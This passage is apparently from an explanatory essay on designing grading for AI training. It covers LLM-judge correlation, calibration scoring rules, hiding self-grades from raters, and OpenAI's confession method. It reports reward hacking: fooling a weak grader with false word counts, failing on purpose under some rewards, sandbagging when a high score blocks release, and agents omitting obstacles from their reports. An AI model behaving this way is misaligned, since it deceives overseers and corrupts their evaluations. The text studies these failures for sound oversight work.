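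With q = 0.3, five raters count as 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent raters. A hundred count as about 3.3, which is roughly the limit, 1/q, for a panel of any size. Adding raters averages out the errors particular to each one, but not the error they share.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for average errors only if all raters' errors have the same variance. The formula also misses a constant shift in scores. If every answer came with a self-assessment of 9 and every rater added half a point, the errors would be no more correlated than before, but the average would be half a point too high.

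LLM judges on a panel make correlated errors even when they see no shared score. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those. On choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to RLHF, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

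Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of material. That comparison favours people, since their own majority defined the right answers, but this probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports judge correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 on different preference datasets, which limit a panel of any size to about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges, respectively. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

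Nobody gave these panels a self-grade or a proposed score, so their correlations come from other causes, such as similar training. A shared self-grade would probably raise those correlations further. Adding judges from other companies might not help much, because Kohli found that judges from different companies shared nearly as many mistakes as judges from the same company.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

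*SAVOR* (2026) notes that preference comparisons teach a model that one answer should beat another, but not that its stated confidence should be numerically correct. When developers know the right answers, they can score the stated confidence directly.

They need a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Damani and colleagues combined it with a reward for being right. If c is the stated confidence, the model earns

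1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
−c² for a wrong answer

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right. The table shows what it earns with different statements.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A model that states confidence c and has probability p of being right scores p² − (c − p)² on average. The second term is zero only when c equals p, so exaggeration and excessive modesty both lower the score. The first term grows with p, so better answers also raise the score.

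Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward lacks this property because it changes linearly with confidence. Suppose a right answer scores one point above the average and a wrong one scores one point below. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right expects a score 0.4 above average, so the adjustment is worth 0.8 × (confidence − 0.5) on average, which is highest when the model states 100 percent. The rule teaches the model whether to state a confidence above or below 50 percent, but rewards it for going all the way to 100 or 0.

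A proper scoring rule can also go wrong if it is the model's only reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different reward formulas. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 (3B) correctly answered questions for which the researchers had sometimes removed a needed source.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
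|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last formula scores only the confidence. An honest model with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 0.21 on average, but a model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence loses nothing. The trained model learned to answer "Unknown" to almost every question.

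Doubling the penalty, as in the third formula, creates the same incentive on hard questions only. The model earns more by failing on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50 percent. At 30 percent, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while deliberate failure earns 0. Accuracy did fall most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. But the same formula barely affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to almost nothing on another, so theory alone isn't enough to predict the size of the drop.

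Tan and colleagues work out which formulas avoid this problem. Higher stated confidence must raise the reward when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong. The model must also get its highest expected reward by stating its true confidence, and that expected reward must rise with the chance of being right. The second formula in the table meets these conditions and produced well-calibrated confidence with little or no loss of accuracy. The first formula left the model overconfident because it rewards only correctness, so stated confidence had no effect on the reward.

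Two practical problems remain. First, the combined rule gives 0 to any answer stated with zero confidence, right or wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this overlap can make training sensitive to the data, and proposes a version in which right answers always earn at least 1 and wrong ones at most 0. Second, a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. If it nearly always states 90 percent or more, it will rarely learn that 40 percent would have earned more. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this problem.

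### When there is no right answer

Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of right answers. That suits mathematics and factual questions, but developers use RLHF largely for tasks such as essays and advice, which have no answer key. For those tasks, developers could score the model's stated confidence against a grader's verdict, so that "70 percent" means a 70 percent chance that the grader will approve. The model would then learn to predict the grader, including the grader's biases. Tan and colleagues note that even ordinary errors in checking answers can affect the confidence a model learns to state.

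If the grader also sees the confidence, the scoring rule stops being proper. Suppose a grader who couldn't see the number would accept half of a model's answers. When the number is visible, each extra 10 points of stated confidence raises the chance of acceptance by 2 points, so that it becomes 0.4 + 0.2c. The combined Brier rule can also be written as 2c − c² for an accepted answer and −c² for a rejected one, so the average reward is

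2c(0.4 + 0.2c) − c² = 0.8c − 0.6c²

The model's reward is highest when it states a confidence c of about 0.67, although the grader accepts only 53 percent of its answers at that level and would accept 50 percent without seeing the number. Exaggerating lowers the model's score under the scoring rule, but it also leads the grader to accept more answers, and in this example the gain is larger than the loss.

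Training can also create the opposite incentive. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write image captions, which a judge checks claim by claim. Hedging every claim with "possibly" or "appears to be" can protect a caption from being marked wrong. The method therefore penalizes words of doubt beyond an allowance that grows with the caption's length. Each word over the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it by 39 percent. But the penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified, so a model may learn to describe a blurred photograph with more confidence than it should.

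### What developers disclose about raters' screens

How far these findings apply to a commercial model depends on what its raters saw. Public preference datasets partly show this, because they contain the texts that raters compared. In the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, about one text in twenty expressed doubt. Together with the general lack of explicit confidence scores, this suggests that raters have mostly responded to wording and that few have seen a numerical score. But the texts and the raters' choices do not show what else was on the screen, such as a proposed score or another model's criticism. None of the studies in this section documents the screens that raters use at the largest AI companies.

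Hosking and colleagues print the full instructions from their study. Two of the three authors worked at Cohere, which trains commercial language models, but this was a research project and may not reflect how Cohere collects its training data. Raters saw a prompt and two answers. Those who rated only overall quality were told to use "whatever criteria you think are important" and to imagine being the chatbot's user. The instructions for quality ratings don't cover how to rate an answer that sounds confident or uncertain.

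When the form required raters to look for specific errors before scoring quality, their scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of raters who judged only quality. Two developers could therefore show raters the same answers and end up with different reward models, and outsiders would be unable to tell why if the developers published the answers and choices without the form.

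## What to hide from graders, and when

Whoever designs a grading form decides which of a model's remarks each grader sees, and can hide a remark from one grader while showing it to another. A team might hide a self-grade from the rater who scores the answer, use it to choose which answers a person should check, and show it to an engineer who investigates failures. These choices have different drawbacks and can fail in different ways.

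### Removing scores and rewriting doubt

If a model returns its self-grade or confidence in a separate field, software can delete that field before a rater or LLM judge sees the answer. This takes almost no effort and is safer than telling graders to ignore the number, since warnings only partly protected LLM judges from anchoring.

Seeing a confidence score can change how people judge a match. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a photo of an armed robber with three faces that a program had supposedly found. The faces had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, participants rated the face marked 98 at 4.21 on average, the one marked 90 at 3.58 and the one marked 84 at 3.20. This is close to a test of self-assessment,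 because participants believed that the program had both proposed the faces and scored them.

The scores did not change whom participants identified as the robber. Those who picked someone chose the three faces about equally often. Ratings may be easier to shift than choices, but only 110 people picked a face, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Deleting a score does not always remove the information it carried. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search. Examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. A team that deletes self-grades but leaves the answers sorted by self-grade could therefore still influence its raters. An answer can also contain a self-grade in prose, such as a closing "this fully solves the problem". And graders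 who can't see one number may rely on another, as the managers apparently did with the previous year's ratings.

Doubt expressed within the answer is harder to remove. A second model could turn "I'm not sure, but the capital is Tarawa" into "The capital is Tarawa" without changing the claim. But if it turned "this medicine is probably safe in pregnancy" into "this medicine is safe in pregnancy", the grader would be marking a dangerous statement that the first model never made. A team could try to remove only the model's doubts about its answer and keep its doubts about the world, but "probably" can express either. The team would have to compare a sample of answers before and after rewriting to see how often the claims changed.

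Forensic scientists have a similar problem. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Context Management Toolbox* that an examiner who compares handwriting also reads the words, whose meaning can bias the comparison. One remedy is to give the expert only part of the evidence. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) gives the example of a pathologist who judges from X-rays whether a person's injuries fit a fall, without knowing the person's race.

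One grader could check a bare list of the factual claims in a model's answer, while a second read the full text and judged whether its tone suited the evidence. An honest warning would then not lower the accuracy score, but it could still earn credit from the second grader. This requires grading each answer twice. If developers trained the model only on the first grade, it would have no incentive to express doubt.

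### Judging before seeing the model's view

A team can also delay showing the model's self-assessment instead of hiding it entirely. The grader records a judgment, sees the model's, and may then revise. Forensic scientists use a version of this called sequential unmasking. An examiner documents the trace from the crime scene, such as a smudged fingerprint, before seeing the suspect's sample, so that the sample can't influence how the examiner reads the trace.

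The original procedure, from 2008, let examiners change their first analysis as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that a record makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. In their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in the first analysis, and the laboratory limits later changes. If an examiner wants to revise a judgment they had called certain, the laboratory could require a second examiner to review it blind, or forbid the change.

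A grading form could work the same way. A rater who was unsure about a 5 could raise it to 7 after seeing a self-grade of 9. If the rater had been sure of the 5, the change would require a new rating from someone who had not seen the self-grade. Dror and colleagues proposed their procedure in a letter to a journal and did not test it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of delaying advice. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave the wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to decide before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient.

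| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, but a lot of it remained. The last column combines all three kinds of delay. Their results did not differ significantly, so they don't show that judging first works better than the other delays.

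Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the delay. Since the delay helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent. By these rough estimates, delaying the advice would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. A team might still accept the loss if wrong grades did more harm than right ones did good.

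The delay also reduces goodwill. Participants found the delayed designs more complex, and people who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A team that chose its grading form based on raters' preferences could end up with the one that misled them most.

Graders who record their own judgment first may still change it after seeing the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' final estimates fell about halfway between their own independent assessments and the AI's advice. They moved towards the advice whether it would improve their estimate or worsen it, and apparently further under time pressure. Giving the advice equal weight is sensible if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors. But there was much less movement in the breast-imaging study, where trainees who could see their own first grades changed fewer than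 a tenth of them.

Raters who judge an answer before seeing the model's self-assessment may also be more willing to admit uncertainty. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people are less willing to say "I don't know" after seeing AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate. Paying them more for accuracy made them admit ignorance more often, but still less often than people who saw no advice. If a rater records "can't tell" before seeing the self-assessment, that record is evidence that the answer was hard to judge.

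The best evidence against judging first comes from medicine. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 doctors to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw it first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). They were also about a minute faster per case, though that difference was significant only after the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

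This system gave good advice. Working alone, it scored highest of all, though not significantly higher than the doctors did with its help. Judging first had little benefit here because it mainly protects people from bad advice. The doctors were also solving the cases themselves, whereas a rater who sees a self-grade is checking work the model has already done.

Judging first lets a team see what the advice changed, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Among the doctors who judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion. These changes can't be counted for the doctors who saw the AI's opinion from the start.

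The AI also seems to have anchored on the doctors. Those who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not keep the two separate. An LLM judge has the same problem, because everything in its prompt can affect what it writes. To get a score that the self-grade can't affect, a team can run the judge without the self-grade, store the score, and add the self-grade only in a second run.

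### Using confidence to choose what people check

A model's confidence can help a team even if no rater sees it. Jain and colleagues used their AI fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. They kept the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and used the majority vote of unaided raters for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. People alone reached 80.6 percent by majority vote.

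The gain is the share of items that go to people multiplied by their advantage on those items. Here it was 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers chose the threshold from a small range that gave the best results on these same sentences, so a team that sets its threshold in advance should expect a slightly smaller gain.

Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the raters also saw the checker's search results and evidence but not its verdict, the display that had not led to over-reliance. Some of that increase may have come from practice, since many of these raters had done the task before. In a later round, routing reached 90.3 percent without assistance.

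Routing can't catch confident mistakes. The checker made about 236 errors, and its accuracy on the two groups of sentences implies that about 125 of them were above the threshold, where no person would look. Raters can also work out that they see only the doubtful cases. If the team added a random sample of high-confidence items, raters could no longer infer the model's confidence from the selection, and the team could estimate how often the model was confidently wrong.

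The checker's confidence came from agreement between repeated runs. If a team instead routed items by the confidence a model wrote next to its answer, and trained the model on the resulting grades, the model could learn to state high confidence to avoid scrutiny.

### What blinding loses

A calibrated self-assessment can contain information that a rater lacks, and hiding it wastes that information if nothing else uses it. To avoid this, software can combine the self-grade with the rater's blind score afterwards, using the best weight from the earlier formula. Because the rater never sees the self-grade, they can't give it too much weight.

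The team would need past answers of known quality to decide how much weight the self-grade gets in the combined score. It should also keep that score out of training, because a model could raise its reward by grading itself more generously. Within those limits, the information in a self-grade is a weak reason to show it to a rater.

The argument against blinding is stronger when a model has done a long piece of work. An AI agent that repairs a program may run hundreds of commands, and a reviewer who sees only the final code can't tell whether the agent ran the tests, skipped a step or changed a file it should have left alone. The reviewer can use the agent's account to decide where to look. Without one, a reviewer with limited time might check less of the work, or check the wrong parts.

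The agent's account may leave out what matters most, such as a missing file that stopped the agent from running a test. Instructing the agent to report every obstacle might reduce such omissions, but a reviewer should still not treat an account that mentions no problems as evidence that nothing went wrong. The reviewer could first list the errors and failed commands in the logs, then check whether the account mentions each one. Reading the account first would make it easier to overlook whatever it omitted.

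### A separate channel for admissions

Developers can also ask for the model's account separately and keep it from affecting the grade. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers a request and is then asked for a "confession". The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it followed each of them, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgments. A confession is therefore a self-assessment, though it focuses on whether the model followed its instructions rather than on a score.

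During training, a separate reward model scores only the confession, and only for honesty. This score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it.

Suppose a model has cheated on a coding task and earned 1 point for the answer. It then writes a confession, which can admit or deny the cheating, and earns another point if the confession is accepted. A false denial has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, and an honest admission has a 90 percent chance. The table shows the average total reward.

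| | Denies cheating | Admits cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Confession kept separate from the answer's reward | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Admission cancels the answer's reward | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With separate rewards, honesty pays more. If the admission cost the model its first point, denial would pay more, and training would favour it.

The method still depends on honest admissions being easier to verify than lies. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they usually are. An admission points the grader to a particular fault, which is easier to confirm than the absence of faults, and a model that cheated on purpose can show how.

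OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This percentage is out of all cases, not just those where it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those.

Another experiment deliberately used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This supports the idea that a grader can confirm a fault it would not have found by itself.

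In follow-up tests by Barak and colleagues, training generally made the model more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. But results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In this test, the model had a reason to sandbag because a high score would stop its release. In most of the missed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

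Separate rewards remove a reason to hide known faults, but they can't make a model report faults it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, for example when instructions were unclear or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Self-grades have the same weakness. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still not mention a problem the form doesn't cover.

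Neither post tests how a confession affects someone who reads it before grading the answer. A long list of instructions marked "fully complied" might make a reviewer less careful, as mammogram readers seemed to be when there were no marks. So it makes sense to keep the confession from whoever grades the answer and give it to a later reviewer.

Developers would also have to resist using a model's confessions to penalize its answers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that if a system monitors a model for bad behaviour, training the model on that system's output could teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

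### One pipeline, field by field

Suppose an AI agent repairs a fault in a company's billing software. It submits the new code with a short message to the user, states 90 percent confidence, and gives itself 9 out of 10. An LLM judge had given an earlier draft a 4. A grader, who may be a person or a model, scores the repair from 1 to 10, and a second reviewer can then look at everything. The recommendations below are a reasonable reading of the evidence, but they have not been tested as a standard.

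| Field | Should the first grader see it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: the code and the message | Yes, unaltered | This is the work being graded. Any doubts in the message stay, because removing them could change its meaning. |
| Reasoning | Not before the first score | It argues for the answer, and a plausible argument can mislead. It can later help a reviewer find the cause of a mistake. |
| Stated confidence | No | Software can use it to choose items for checking, and the team can compare it with the outcome later. |
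| Self-grade | No | It is on the grader's own scale, so it is easy to adopt. Software can combine it with the blind score if its past accuracy is known. |
| Earlier score | No | It belongs to a different draft, and a low one can make a judge reject an improved version. |
| Model identity | No | It says nothing about this particular repair. The team needs it only when it compares models. |
| Tool logs | Yes, without the agent's summary or any scores | They record what the agent did, including failed commands and whether the tests ran. |

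What to hide depends on the grader's task. A grader who assesses the quality of the reasoning has to see it, and one who assesses calibration needs the model's stated confidence. The calibration grader should record an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right before seeing the model's number.

If a team shows graders an earlier judgment, its source can matter. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers of mammograms who followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader,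 at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent with a human, so second readers' willingness to overrule the AI did not make up for its false alarms.

It is unclear whether the first grader should begin with the answer or the logs, and experts disagree about similar choices. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then turn to the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, but others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

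In the billing repair, a log full of failed attempts might lower a grader's opinion of code that works, while polished code might lead the grader to skim the log. A grader scoring the code could reasonably read the code first, and one scoring the agent's conduct could start with the log.

### How a team can measure its own anchoring

Blinding also lets researchers check a judge against people who have not seen its scores. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a way of changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers. Three LLM judges scored 918 of the resulting answers. Two blinded annotators then checked 180 of them, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers had specified this subset in advance to cover every combination of model, behaviour and strength of adjustment, so they could not pick only answers that favoured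 the judges.

If people and judges agreed on 80 percent of 180 answers, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough for many purposes. A team that copies the design should hide the judges' scores from the annotators, because seeing them would raise agreement even where the judges were wrong. It should also specify what else "blinded" covers, such as which version of the model wrote each answer and what the other annotator decided. The person who settles disagreements should label the answer before seeing the other two labels.

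To find out whether self-grades influence its raters, a team can show them on a random half of the items and compare the average scores of the two halves. The number of items needed in each half is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the smallest shift that the team wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of size d. For a shift of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 1, this gives

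n = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.04 = 392

The team therefore needs 784 items in total. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many. If a small test finds no shift, there may still be one. With 100 items in each half, the margin of error is about 0.28 points, so the test could easily miss a shift of 0.2.

It is more efficient to have two raters grade each item, one who sees the self-grade and one who doesn't. Comparing their scores item by item removes the effect of differences in quality between items, so the team needs 392 × (1 − q) items, where q is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item. If q is 0.5, that is 196 items and 392 gradings, half as many gradings as before.

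Suppose the average score is 6.3 without the self-grades and 6.5 with them, and the self-grades average 8.3. Raters have then moved 0.2 points across a 2-point gap, or 10 percent of the way to the self-grades, close to the managers' 9 percent. But if raters raise scores after high self-grades and lower them after low ones, the two effects may cancel out in the average.

The team should therefore also compare how closely scores follow self-grades in each half. If each extra point of self-grade goes with 0.3 extra points from raters who can't see it and 0.5 from raters who can, seeing it added 0.2. To find out whether this added influence makes ratings more or less accurate, the team could have experts who haven't seen the self-grades score a sample from both halves, then check which half's ratings are closer to the experts'.

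Raters who see self-grades on half of their items may learn that the model nearly always gives itself a 9, and this could affect how they score the rest. Keeping each rater in one group avoids the problem but requires more items, because some raters are stricter than others. If each rater grades m randomly assigned items, and scores from the same rater correlate at q, the number of items needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)q. With 20 items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,140 items from 57 raters.

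The test is easier with an LLM judge, which can score the same answers with a high self-grade, a low one and none, without remembering its earlier scores. The condition with no self-grade is essential, as the test of warnings on GPT-4.1 showed. A team should repeat the test when its raters gain experience or when it changes the model or the judge, because the earlier result may no longer hold. DeepMind's raters, for example, stopped benefiting from the checker's evidence as they gained practice.
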